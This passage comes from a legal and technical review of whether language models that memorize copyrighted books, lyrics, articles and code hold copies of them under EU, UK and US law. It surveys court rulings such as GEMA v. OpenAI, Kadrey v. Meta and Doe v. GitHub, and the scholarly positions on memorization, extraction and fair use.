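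In technical terms, the Munich test is closest to approximate extraction with ordinary prompts, and it doesn't require an exact match. At least some of the output must have differed from the originals, because GEMA also complained, in a claim the court dismissed, that the chatbot had attributed altered lyrics to the lyricists. The court relied on the length and complexity of the lyrics to rule out chance. A researcher would want a matched comparison, for example with songs released after training. The court's approach is safe for several lines of a distinctive lyric, which a model is extremely unlikely to produce by accident, but it would be less safe for a short chorus of common phrases.

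Haviv and colleagues write in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that the court relied heavily on findings from computer science. The court's critics don't dispute that models memorize. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court mistook AI training for copying. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, objects mainly that the mining exception loses much of its value if memorization infringes, because developers may copy works to train a model but may not keep the resulting model. Okoń proposes either placing memorization outside the reproduction right or adding criteria to limit when it infringes. The Munich Higher Regional Court, where the case is pending, could take up either proposal.

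### London: weights that store no photographs

The High Court had to apply a different rule to different evidence. Stability AI had not trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom, so Getty relied on provisions against importing and distributing an "infringing copy". The judge held that copying photographs to make a model does not make the model an infringing copy, because an infringing copy must itself be a copy and the weights did not store any of the photographs.

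Lemley and Cooper quote the judgment's statements that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images and that a single training image has only a limited effect on the parameters. Both statements are true of most images, but neither rules out memorization. A memorized lyric isn't stored directly as letters either. The effect of a single image is close to a counterfactual measure of memorization, which can be low even for works that a model reproduces very well. The passage would therefore be a poor reason to reject a claim about a famous photograph that appears on thousands of websites. Getty had made no such claim, so the judge did not need to address this problem.

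Getty did extract its trademark. According to Haviv and colleagues, it obtained images bearing the mark by imitating the exact grammar and structure of its own captions, and the court recognised this dependence on prior knowledge as a limitation. They add that copyright does not protect this kind of watermark. The watermark still shows why repetition matters, because it appeared on so many training images that the model could learn it even if it retained none of the photographs underneath.

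The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest because the evidence differed so much. The English reasoning leaves open what should happen when a claimant proves that a model has stored a particular work, and how a claimant could prove it. These questions will matter if Getty's appeal succeeds or if a better-prepared claimant brings a similar case.

### Luxembourg: an opinion about a chatbot's answers

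The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for all member states, but its first case on generative AI is badly suited to the task. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over answers from the chatbot Gemini, using as its example an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Gemini's summary included details that were not in the article, such as the dimensions of a special pool.

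Gemini can look up web pages while it answers a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If its answer resembles an article, the wording may come from a page it just retrieved rather than from its weights. Anyone who wants to use a chatbot's output as evidence of memorization has to rule out retrieval first.

At the hearing, one of the judges asked whether Google acknowledged a risk of textual memorization, according to Hong, a reporter for Courthouse News. Google's lawyer conceded that statistical systems cannot completely exclude it, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

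Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) has a separate subsection on "the trained model in itself". This subsection is in a part on training that he considers hypothetical, since nothing indicated that Google had used Like Company's articles to train its models. He addresses the training questions only to assist the Court, and warns that some of his views on them are provisional. His remarks about the model are therefore weak authority for either side, and the Court can decide the case without considering the model.

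The CJEU's Spanish-language press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports the Advocate General's view that the text and data mining exception, as a rule, permits the use of protected works to train language models. This conflicts with the Munich court's view that the exception does not extend to training. It would help OpenAI on appeal if the CJEU agreed with him, but a developer would still have to show that a lyric retained in the finished model serves text and data mining, because the exception covers copies made for that purpose.

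For chatbot answers, Szpunar proposes a standard instead of a threshold. An answer may infringe if it reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original, or if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. Repeating the facts is allowed. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Applying this standard does not require measuring memorization. The opinion does not bind the Court, which has not yet ruled.

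### From fixed weights to fixed works

In the United States, the dispute is over whether a work is "fixed" in the weights, meaning that the weights hold it in a sufficiently stable form. The United States Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, addressed this question in its 2025 report on generative AI training. As Lemley and Cooper summarise its position, the weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything contained in them is also a fixed copy. They note that the Office cites no case for this.

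The premise is hard to dispute, since a file of weights on a disk is as stable as any other file. The conclusion depends on what "contained" means. If a model contains all the information it has retained about a work, then even the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that nobody could ever extract by sampling are fixed copies. If it contains only the text a user can get out, the file's stability doesn't establish that the text is fixed, because the same prompt may return the text on one run and something else on the next.

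Cooper and Grimmelmann make the fullest argument that a model can be a copy. They define memorization by four conditions: someone can recover text from the model, the text nearly matches the original, it makes up a substantial part of a work, and it comes from one particular item in the training data. When a model meets these conditions, they argue, "the model is a 'copy' of that training data" under copyright law.

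The breadth of the statute supports this argument. It covers works fixed "by any method now known or later developed", including works that people can perceive or reproduce only with the help of a machine. Courts readily treat a novel on a hard drive as a copy, even though nobody can read it without a computer. On this view, the weights are another way of encoding the work, and the software that runs the model does the job of the word processor. The statute requires that the work can be retrieved from the object, so it does not matter that nobody can identify which weights hold a particular chapter.

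Cooper and Grimmelmann add that the probability of producing the text must be high enough to rule out coincidence. They treat extraction as a symptom of memorization, so in their view the copy exists once training ends, whether or not anyone extracts it.

However, a model may give a passage a probability that is too high to be coincidence but still far too low for any user to see the text. This hardly mattered in 2024, when researchers could not reliably detect passages with such low probabilities. Matched comparisons can now detect them, so the four-part definition could cover much more text than it was originally expected to cover, depending on how strictly a court reads "possible to reconstruct".

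### A functional test

Lemley and Cooper start from the same technical facts and reach a narrower conclusion. Cooper is an author of both articles, so the difference lies in the legal analysis. (Lemley has represented defendants in AI copyright cases, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

The wording of the Copyright Act cannot by itself settle whether a trained model is a copy. The Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed, and defines a work as fixed when it is embodied in a copy "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this means that an object made without the author's permission is never a copy, so nobody could infringe by making one. Courts have ignored this problem for decades and presumably will keep doing so. But a judge who cannot rely on the literal text has to consider how the law has treated comparable technologies.

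The analogy to compressed files and compiled programs supports the claimants. A compressed song omits some of the original sound, and a compiled program looks nothing like its source code. Courts can still treat both as copies because the same file gives the same result every time.

Video games are a harder comparison. American courts have held that a game's images are fixed even though no two players see the same sequence, because much of what appears on screen stays the same from one game to the next. Lemley and Cooper contrast this with *No Man's Sky*, a game that generates planets, partly at random, when a player arrives at them. A court would probably say that a planet nobody has visited is not yet in the game, even though the program can produce it. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that a garden is too changeable to be fixed. Lemley and Cooper think that decision goes too far, because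 gardeners can follow a plan and get broadly the result they intended.

What distinguishes these cases, in their view, is partly how much a person has to put in to get the work out. A file needs only its name. A word processor needs the whole text. Language models can be close to either extreme, depending on the work:

- Llama 3.1 70B produces the first *Harry Potter* novel from a short opening, and does so again whenever someone repeats the procedure. Lemley and Cooper expect a court to find a copy in the model, or at least a near-perfect blueprint for one.
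- Some works are more weakly memorized but still easy to extract. A passage with a probability of only 0.1% may be the most probable continuation of its prompt, and beam search can then return it in a single run.
- Some works appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, and no deterministic method recovers them. Here they expect courts to find no copy.
- Others, such as *Sandman Slim*, don't appear at all with current methods, so there is no copy in any meaningful legal sense.

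It is difficult to decide whether a model contains a work that it takes thousands of attempts to reproduce. Suppose a user gets a page of a copyrighted novel once in 1,000 attempts. If the model already contains that page because it can generate it, then it seems to contain the other 999 outputs as well. Because its possible outputs branch at every token, it also seems to contain more unwritten texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It is more natural to say that the model creates each text when someone runs it.

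Lemley and Cooper also give the best objection to their own argument. The page from the novel may have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the other 999 outputs has a probability of one in 100 million. Another 1,000 attempts would probably produce the page again, but none of the others. Training has therefore given the page a special status. They accept that the model has memorized such a page in the technical sense, but doubt that this makes the model a copy in law. The statute requires a work to persist for more than a transitory period, and two federal appeals courts have held that a few seconds in a computer's buffer are too short. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a model no one has run yet holds a set of ingredients rather than a finished product.

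The ingredients metaphor is weaker than the rest of the argument. A model uses the same weights and calculations to produce *Harry Potter* as to produce a page that appears once in 1,000 attempts, so if the metaphor applies to one, it applies to both. They differ only in how reliably the model produces them. Reliability is a sensible basis for a legal distinction, but it comes in degrees, and nothing in the weights marks the point at which ingredients become a copy.

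The test's result also depends on the extraction methods available. Lemley and Cooper expect later methods to extract more than today's can, and they accept that the answer for a given work may change. A developer could release a model from which nobody can readily extract a certain novel, and learn two years later that a new search procedure recovers it in a single run. The model would then have become an infringing copy even though its weights had not changed. A test based on what is encoded, such as Cooper and Grimmelmann's, avoids this in principle, since a better method would only reveal a copy that was already there. In practice, a developer could not know at release, under either test, how later methods would change the result.

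### What follows if the model is a copy

Lemley and Cooper call the outcome they predict "unsatisfying as a policy matter", partly because of its effect on open models. Every download would make another infringing copy, so a company that publishes its weights may face liability for copies all over the world. A company that keeps a similar model on its own servers makes far fewer copies, even though the public may be able to extract just as much from it. Okoń makes the same complaint about European law, so the problem does not depend on the American definition of a copy.

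Remedies are another difficulty. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporate its articles. Lemley and Cooper see good reasons for a court to refuse, but the milder remedy of removing a single work may be impossible, and trying can damage the model in unexpected ways. The infringing part can also be small, since a model that has memorized a few protected pages of a novel is a copy of those pages, and the owner does not need to show that it memorized the rest.

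Even if a court found that the model is a copy, its developer would not necessarily be liable. Fair use might protect a copy that never appears in the model's output, for much the same reasons that American courts have accepted for training. Lemley and Cooper also suggest that courts could treat an inaccessible copy as trivial, or *de minimis*. When a film briefly shows a painting in the background, a court may excuse the copying even if the whole painting is visible, because viewers would hardly notice it. Text that users cannot practically extract from a product might qualify similarly. No court has applied the doctrine this way, and a study that Lemley and Cooper cite found that the argument usually fails even in ordinary cases.

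If courts accepted the defence that the copy is trivial, they would be measuring something other than memorization. A filter that hides the text from users could make the copy trivial even though the weights stay the same. The defence would depend on tests of the product, and it would help a company with a well-guarded chatbot more than one that publishes its weights.

### Information that is not yet a copy

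Haviv and colleagues argue that being able to extract a work from a model does not mean the model contains a copy of it. They accept that a trained model holds information about its training data, and that some tasks cannot be learned without retaining such information. In their view, the legal question is whether anyone can retrieve the work in the ordinary way, as a standard program opens a PDF.

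Their clearest example is an encrypted PDF whose key nobody holds. It contains exactly as much information about the document as the unencrypted file, but it is arguably not a copy, because nobody can read it. They also mention a file deleted from a hard drive. An expert with enough prior knowledge and effort may be able to reconstruct it, but that is different from opening a file that is still there. They argue that extraction is more like reconstructing the deleted file. Researchers choose prompts to get a particular text out, and often take the prompts from that text. For example, Cooper's team extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* with prompts from the novel.

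These examples are persuasive for passages that only a specialist with the book could recover, but much less so for the song lyrics, which ordinary requests produced, or for *Harry Potter*, whose opening anyone can find. In those cases the "key" is public and short. Haviv and colleagues accept that a model can contain a copy, and give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple model whose parameters are the training data. They want a theory of extraction that, like a PDF reader, works without prior knowledge of the text, and they acknowledge that nobody has one yet.

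Functional MRI signals carry information about the picture a person is looking at, but nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of it. The software that reconstructs the picture has learned from many natural images, and it fills in what the signals leave out. Haviv and colleagues suspect that extraction works similarly, with the prompt and the researcher's knowledge filling the gaps.

Lemley and Cooper point out that extraction involves no second system. They also object that the comparison confuses whether training encoded a text in the weights with whether anyone can observe it. The prompt affects only the second. If a passage appears with one prompt but not another, this shows that some prompts make the passage easier to decode, not that the prompt supplied it.

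Lemley and Cooper are right about the prompt, provided that someone has checked how much it contributes. But the objection still applies in another form, because a language model is itself very good at filling gaps and could complete a passage from fragments and general knowledge without a second system. Matched comparisons have ruled out this explanation for passages from several books, since gap-filling should work about as well on new text of the same kind. The analogy, as Haviv and colleagues present it, includes no such comparison for its pictures. The evidence therefore supports Lemley and Cooper's view that the information is in the weights, but Haviv and colleagues can still argue that information alone is not a copy.

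The argument that the user who writes the prompt makes the copy rests partly on an analogy with American cases about automated systems. In one, which concerned a cable company's remote video recorder, the court held that subscribers, not the company, made the recordings by choosing the programmes. But the dispute in that case was about who had made the recordings, and nobody doubted that they existed. The claim against a model's developer is that training put a copy in the weights, and the developer carried out that training earlier, without any user's involvement.

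A more radical objection is that memorized text does not infringe copyright while it stays in the model, even if the weights contain it. Scholars such as Oren Bracha argue that copyright protects expression, so it does not cover a purely physical reproduction that nobody reads. But Lemley and Cooper note that American courts have generally rejected the idea that a copy must communicate something to a person, and have found infringement in intermediate copies that customers never saw.

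### Thin and thick protection

Haviv and colleagues would rather assess what a model produces. The standard they propose depends on how much protected expression a work contains. A mostly factual news report has thin protection, so only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes. A novel with developed characters has thick protection, which can extend to a retelling in different words.

This explains why they consider memorization neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. A model may memorize a phone number, which copyright doesn't protect. Conversely, an image generator can draw Super Mario in a pose and setting that match no picture in its training data. The image may infringe because the character is recognisable, even though a test for memorized images would find no match.

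They want researchers who claim that a result matters for copyright to report four things:

- whether the output is substantially similar to protected expression;
- whether the similarity is literal;
- whether it persists across different prompts;
- whether similar output would arise without access to the original work.

Only the last of these resembles a test of memorization. It requires roughly what a matched comparison provides, although Haviv and colleagues do not describe a procedure.

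The output-based approach of Haviv and colleagues identifies infringing outputs more accurately than any count of matching tokens, and it fits the American test of substantial similarity. It does not settle whether the model itself is a copy. Someone who publishes weights that readily yield a novel has arguably distributed the novel, even if no infringing output exists yet. If only outputs count, the novelist has to wait until someone generates the text, and might then have to pursue individual users. Haviv and colleagues have reasons to accept this result, but a better measure of similarity cannot justify their choice about who should bear the risk.

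### The dispute over compression

The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects to another argument, that a model is a copy of its training data because it is a compressed version of that data. He calls this the fallacy of compression. Claimants have quoted in court a 2022 remark by the then head of Stability AI, who said the company had squeezed 100 terabytes of images into a file of a few gigabytes. That description makes a model sound like a ZIP archive or an MP3 file, which anyone would call a copy. But "compression" ordinarily implies that the user can get the original back. A ZIP archive restores every file, and an MP3 plays the whole song with some loss of quality. A language model cannot reproduce most of its training data, even with some loss of quality, because the information it holds is inherently probabilistic.

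Lemley and Cooper answer that Sag has refuted the everyday comparison but not the technical claim. In information theory, a model that predicts text well can encode that text in fewer bits, whether or not the result resembles an MP3. The encoding keeps almost everything in memorized passages. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, and Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that some parts of the picture are much sharper than others.

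Sag and Lemley and Cooper disagree less than the word "fallacy" suggests. Sag accepts that particular instances of memorization matter for copyright. Lemley and Cooper say that good compression on average does not turn a model into an archive of its training data, and that no model they know of contains copies of all the works on which it trained. Both positions rule out the argument that a model must be a copy of everything because training compresses, and the argument that it cannot be a copy of anything because most of its training data is irretrievable. A claimant has to show what a given model has retained of a given work, which general statements about compression cannot do.

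The legal tests differ mainly in how easily the work must come out of the model:

| Source | Legal test | Technical definition it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Munich court | The model returns the lyrics nearly word for word after simple prompts | Approximate extraction, with no set length, tolerance or number of attempts |
| High Court, London | The weights store the work; copying during training is not enough | Encoding of a particular work, with no set method of proof |
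| Szpunar (chatbot answers) | The answer recognisably reuses an article's expression and replaces the original, or the chatbot reached the article unlawfully | Similarity of outputs, whatever their source |
| US Copyright Office | The fixed weights contain the work | Memorization, however hard the text is to extract |
| Cooper and Grimmelmann | Someone can reconstruct a near-exact, substantial portion of a specific work | Approximate extraction, at a probability that excludes coincidence |
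| Lemley and Cooper | Extraction is straightforward | Approximate extraction within a small number of attempts |
| Haviv and colleagues | The output takes protected expression, judged by thin or thick protection | Similarity of outputs; memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient |
| Sag | The model has memorized a particular work in a way that matters for copyright | Memorization of individual works; compression in general is irrelevant |

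## What United States courts ask of model outputs

American courts have not yet ruled on whether a model's weights contain copies, so memorization has mostly come before them as evidence about outputs. Someone who claims that an output infringes has to show that it is substantially similar to the original work. A developer that defends its training copies as fair use has to address four factors in the Copyright Act. The fourth is the effect on the market for the work, and some users may not buy a book if they can get it out of a model.

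### Fifty tokens in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate collections and training its Llama models on them. Meta did not dispute that it had copied the books, so the claim over training depended on whether the copying was fair use. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

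The authors argued, among other things, that Llama could reproduce parts of their books. Meta's expert tested this with prompts designed to draw out training text and got no more than 50 tokens of the books from any Llama model. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests from the model most prone to regurgitation, but she conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

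Lawyers often describe this limit as 50 words. In his statement of the facts, Chhabria writes "50 words and punctuation marks" and explains that these are tokens, but he later shortens this to "50 words". If the experts counted tokens as researchers do, the limit was about 37 words, or roughly 0.05% of a 75,000-word novel.

Chhabria gave the finding a lot of weight. He used it to reject the argument that readers would turn to Llama instead of buying the books. It also helped Meta on two other factors, because a model that outputs so little does not repackage the books, and the amount Meta copied matters less if hardly any of it reaches the public. For comparison, he cited a 2015 decision in which a federal appeals court allowed Google Books to show searchers snippets that could add up to 16% of a book. That court stressed that the snippets were scattered and warned that a continuous block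 of the same size would raise "a very different question". Chhabria added that even a small portion can matter if it is the heart of the work.

The expert evidence is harder to interpret than the judgment suggests. Fifty tokens is also the usual continuation length in extraction research, and a test that checks only the next 50 tokens cannot find a longer run. Chhabria does not report how much text the experts tried to obtain, so the limit may reflect the tests as well as the model. He also does not explain how the authors' expert chose her passages. If they were a random sample, success in 60% of tests would be an extremely high rate of memorization, which is hard to reconcile with her concession. She may have chosen passages that the model was likely to reproduce.

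### What a test of one book settles

Researchers outside the case extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from a model in the same family, Llama 3.1 70B, but their procedure failed on Kadrey's own *Sandman Slim*. This doesn't contradict Chhabria's finding, because the finding covered only the plaintiffs' books and J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff.

Ta-Nehisi Coates was a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. In a matched comparison, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of his book *We Were Eight Years in Power*. That figure includes passages that may be practically impossible to extract, and the researchers supplied the true opening of every passage, so it doesn't show that a user could read a third of the book. But it makes the statement that Llama cannot produce enough text "to matter" less secure for Coates than for Kadrey, and the two plaintiffs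 may have needed different answers.

A successful test on one book can establish that a given model yields that book under a given procedure. It provides little evidence about other books, even one the developer downloaded on the same day and used for the same purpose. Such book-by-book evidence suits a ruling like Chhabria's, which binds only the thirteen authors, but it is awkward for class actions, where one case decides the claims of thousands of people. Plaintiffs seeking damages as a class generally have to show that the questions they share outweigh their individual ones. A developer can argue that memorization is an individual question because someone has to measure it separately for each book.

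Failing to extract an author's book from a model is less conclusive than extracting it, since the failure may be due to the test. Kadrey could ask for a better extraction method, but a court has to decide on the evidence it has.

### Commercial models and the price of a paperback

Llama's weights are public, but most people use commercial products with safeguards against regurgitation. Lemley and Cooper cite a study of such products, *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, which Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang released in January 2026. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The run on Claude cost about $120, and the others less than $10 each.

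An expert with these results could not testify, as the experts in *Kadrey* did, that the models output only a sentence or two. It is less clear whether the results prove market substitution. The fourth fair use factor concerns people who would use the output in place of the book, and hardly anyone would pay $120 to extract a book that costs a tenth as much in paperback. Even at a few dollars, a novel missing a quarter of its text is a poor replacement. But the cost of extraction may fall, and one person who extracts a book can share it with others.

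Substitution is easier to imagine for short works. Liu and colleagues, whose study Authors Alliance quotes, ask why anyone would respect a paywall if an AI system will provide the article without one. Authors Alliance replies that a passage on its own does not compete in the same market as the book, and cites Google Books. That argument holds for scattered passages of a novel, but not for a song lyric or news article that a user can get in full with one request.

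### Memorization without infringing outputs

Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* in the same federal district two days before the *Kadrey* ruling. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) notes that both judges found training to be fair use on the facts before them. On memorization, Chhabria examined how much text came out of the model, while Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books and still ruled that training them was fair use.

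Alsup could do this because the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Anthropic had placed software between the model and the public to filter what came out. He wrote that the authors would have a different case if users had received infringing outputs, and that they could bring one if that ever happened. (He did not excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. The company later settled, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning on memorization.)

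*Bartz* is therefore of limited use for measuring memorization. Alsup did not have to decide how much of a book a model must retain to have memorized it, or how to prove it, since the answer would not have changed the result. His ruling shows that even conceded memorization may not defeat a fair use defence when none of the memorized text reaches users. The ruling is weaker support for a developer that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

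### Harm without copying

Chhabria thought that the authors had neglected their best argument, which he calls market dilution. Under this theory, a model can harm the market for the books it was trained on by enabling people to produce huge numbers of competing works, even if those works copy nothing. For example, a human novelist loses a sale when a reader buys a machine-written romance novel instead of theirs.

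Alsup had dismissed this kind of harm in *Bartz*, comparing it to the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria called the comparison "inapt", because one person with a model can generate countless works in a tiny fraction of the time. Meta, supported by an article by Matthew Sag, argued that a model's outputs count as market harm only if they infringe. Chhabria answered that indirect substitution is still substitution. His economic argument is stronger, since a lost sale costs the author the same whether or not the output that replaced it infringes. The legal question is open, because competition from works that take no protected expression is usually lawful.

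The plaintiffs lost on this point because they had almost no evidence for it. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether those books would compete with the plaintiffs' own, how many sales they would take, and how much of the threat came from training on copyrighted books. He wrote that the last question requires a comparison with models trained without copyrighted books, not with a world without language models.

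This comparison resembles counterfactual memorization, but it removes all copyrighted books at once and measures sales instead of text. Removing only *Sandman Slim* from the training data would barely affect Llama's ability to write fantasy novels, just as removing one page containing a famous lyric barely affects how well a model reproduces the lyric. Under the fourth factor, courts avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the defendant's conduct were widespread.

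Dilution and regurgitation claims also tend to favour different plaintiffs. Extraction works best on famous books, while Chhabria expects dilution to spare established writers such as Agatha Christie and hurt lesser-known ones, possibly including some who would have become as famous. An author like Kadrey, whose novel the model did not reproduce, might therefore do better to present sales figures than another extraction test.

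If market dilution becomes the main argument, memorization will matter less, because a model that had memorized nothing could still flood a market. Other judges don't have to follow either ruling. Authors Alliance calls dilution a novel theory and says critics have been right to question it.

Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, lost a fair use case even though its search tool returned court opinions and did not regurgitate the headnotes at issue. Ross built the tool to compete with the legal database Westlaw, using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law). Lemley and Cooper explain that the trial court rejected fair use primarily because Ross was developing a market substitute. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed on 29 September 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v.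 ROSS* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that this was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Because the case involved a direct competitor and not a general-purpose language model, it is uncertain how much the ruling helps novelists.

### The *New York Times* litigation

The most important pending dispute over outputs is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined cases that the *New York Times*, other publishers and a group of authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Stein has decided which claims may continue, but not yet whether any output infringes.

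In April 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the claim that some outputs were substantially similar to the newspapers' articles, according to Lemley and Cooper. He did dismiss the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim over "abridgments" of its articles, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports. Later that year, he let the authors' claims over outputs continue. According to Particle News' *Judge lets authors download and output claims proceed against OpenAI*, he thought a reasonable jury could find that ChatGPT's summaries and its outline for a sequel to George R. R. Martin's fantasy series were substantially similar to the originals.

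A test for exact matches would find few in a summary or an outline. The different results for news and fiction fit Haviv and colleagues' distinction between thin protection for factual reports and thick protection for novels. But a claimant still has to point to particular outputs. Lemley and Cooper note that a California court rejected the argument that everything a model produces infringes the books in its training data.

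The evidence now before Stein is about how often ChatGPT copies text. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief of 23 October in which OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million sampled ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying. It adds that the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates. These are OpenAI's arguments, not findings of the court.

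Twenty-four in 20 million is about one in 830,000. If the expert's search was sensitive enough, this rate is good evidence that ordinary users seldom received copied articles, but it is poor evidence about what the model has memorized. Most conversations have nothing to do with news, so they lower the rate without testing whether the model can reproduce an article. The share of requests for an article that returned its text would be more informative. A filter would also lower the rate without changing the weights. To get around this, the publishers have sought output logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against regurgitation. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

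A low rate can also produce a large total. If the sample is representative, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim reproductions. Whether these harm the market for newspapers depends on which articles are reproduced and how much of each appears, which the rate does not measure.

Both sides asked Stein in September to decide fair use without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside parties, and he had not ruled by mid-November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The United States government is among those supporting fair use, and several briefs attack market dilution (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, argues that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably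 is not. The reproduction in the second case comes from retrieval rather than memorization.

The argument that regurgitation is rare may be harder to sustain for song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic* have asked a California judge to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs. Their motion, which Authors Alliance quotes, cites an internal Anthropic report that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". At a hearing on 30 October 2026, the judge complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. An overall memorization rate would not help her much, because she needs to know which outputs contain lyrics, how much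 they contain and what users had asked for.

### Identical copies in *Doe v. GitHub*

The closest thing to a bright line in these cases concerns missing copyright notices. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or the terms of a licence. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that the coding assistant Copilot reproduced their open-source code without the attribution that their licences require.

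In 2024, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the programmers' DMCA claims in Doe 1 v. GitHub. He held that such claims cover only identical copies, not substantially similar ones, and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any identical copies (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). The idea behind such a rule is that a name can be removed only from a copy that had it. If someone writes a poem similar to another poet's, the new poem may infringe, but it never carried the first poet's name.

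The identicality rule is the closest of the tests in these cases to exact extraction. Changing one variable name in a copied program could defeat a claim under this rule, whereas under substantial similarity a copyist cannot avoid liability by making trivial changes. Conversely, a few lines of standard code may match exactly and still not infringe, because they contain no protected expression. An identicality rule would also encourage the wrong kind of safeguard, since the altered copies of code that Copilot has produced despite its filter would fall outside the rule even if any programmer could recognise them.

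The rule is also less precise than it sounds. If Copilot exactly reproduced a 20-line function from a 10,000-line program, a court would have to decide whether to compare the output with the function, which it matches, or with the whole program, which it doesn't match.

Tigar allowed the programmers to appeal before the rest of the case ended. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, the question for the Ninth Circuit was whether the statute imposes an "identicality" requirement. The appeals court affirmed the dismissal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Judge Eric Miller wrote that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work.

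This ground makes the closeness of the match much less important. The programmers lost even though they had alleged that Copilot sometimes produces "identical copies" of its training code and given examples of "essentially verbatim" copies of their own code. Miller accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and so had a right to sue, but the court refused to consider a separate theory about inputs because they had forfeited it. Their two contract claims were not part of the appeal.

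*Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomes the decision as a refusal to stretch a narrow provision. The court's reasoning depends on treating each output as a new work. If a later court found that a model's weights contain a copy of some code and its licence, programmers could argue that an output without the licence had lost something the copy contained. That would bring back the question of whether weights are copies, which the appeals court avoids by treating outputs as new works.

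### Which measurements help in court

For claims over outputs, these rulings favour approximate extraction of particular works, with examples that a judge or jury can read beside the originals. Word-for-word matches are strong evidence of copying, but Stein's decisions on summaries and outlines show that claims can extend to outputs that a test of shared wording would miss. Counterfactual scores and compression ratios have played no visible part in the rulings. They might help to prove that a model learned from a work, but they don't show what a user received.

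In fair use cases, the length and continuity of the text matter more than the number of matches. Under the reasoning in *Google Books*, one unbroken chapter is more damaging than the same number of words in fragments, so coverage that consists mostly of five-word matches should carry little weight. Evidence about real users also matters, because an expert who recovers a novel with a specialist procedure shows only that the text is available, and the owner still has to connect that to lost sales.

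Fifty tokens was the most that the experts reported a model producing, and Judge Chhabria considered it too little to affect the market for these books, though 50 tokens could be an entire short poem. He did not set 50 tokens as a limit, but developers could easily come to treat it as an informal safe harbour and test whether a model ever produces a 51st. He also wrote that fair use has "few bright-line rules", and no ruling, including his, gives a number of words, a similarity score or a rate of regurgitation at which a developer's defence fails.

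## Data protection law and European AI rules

A court in a copyright case usually compares a model's text with the original, because copyright protects an author's expression. Data protection law protects people and applies to information about them in any wording. A model that outputs someone's phone number or diagnosis in a newly worded sentence has disclosed personal data, even if a search for matching text finds nothing.

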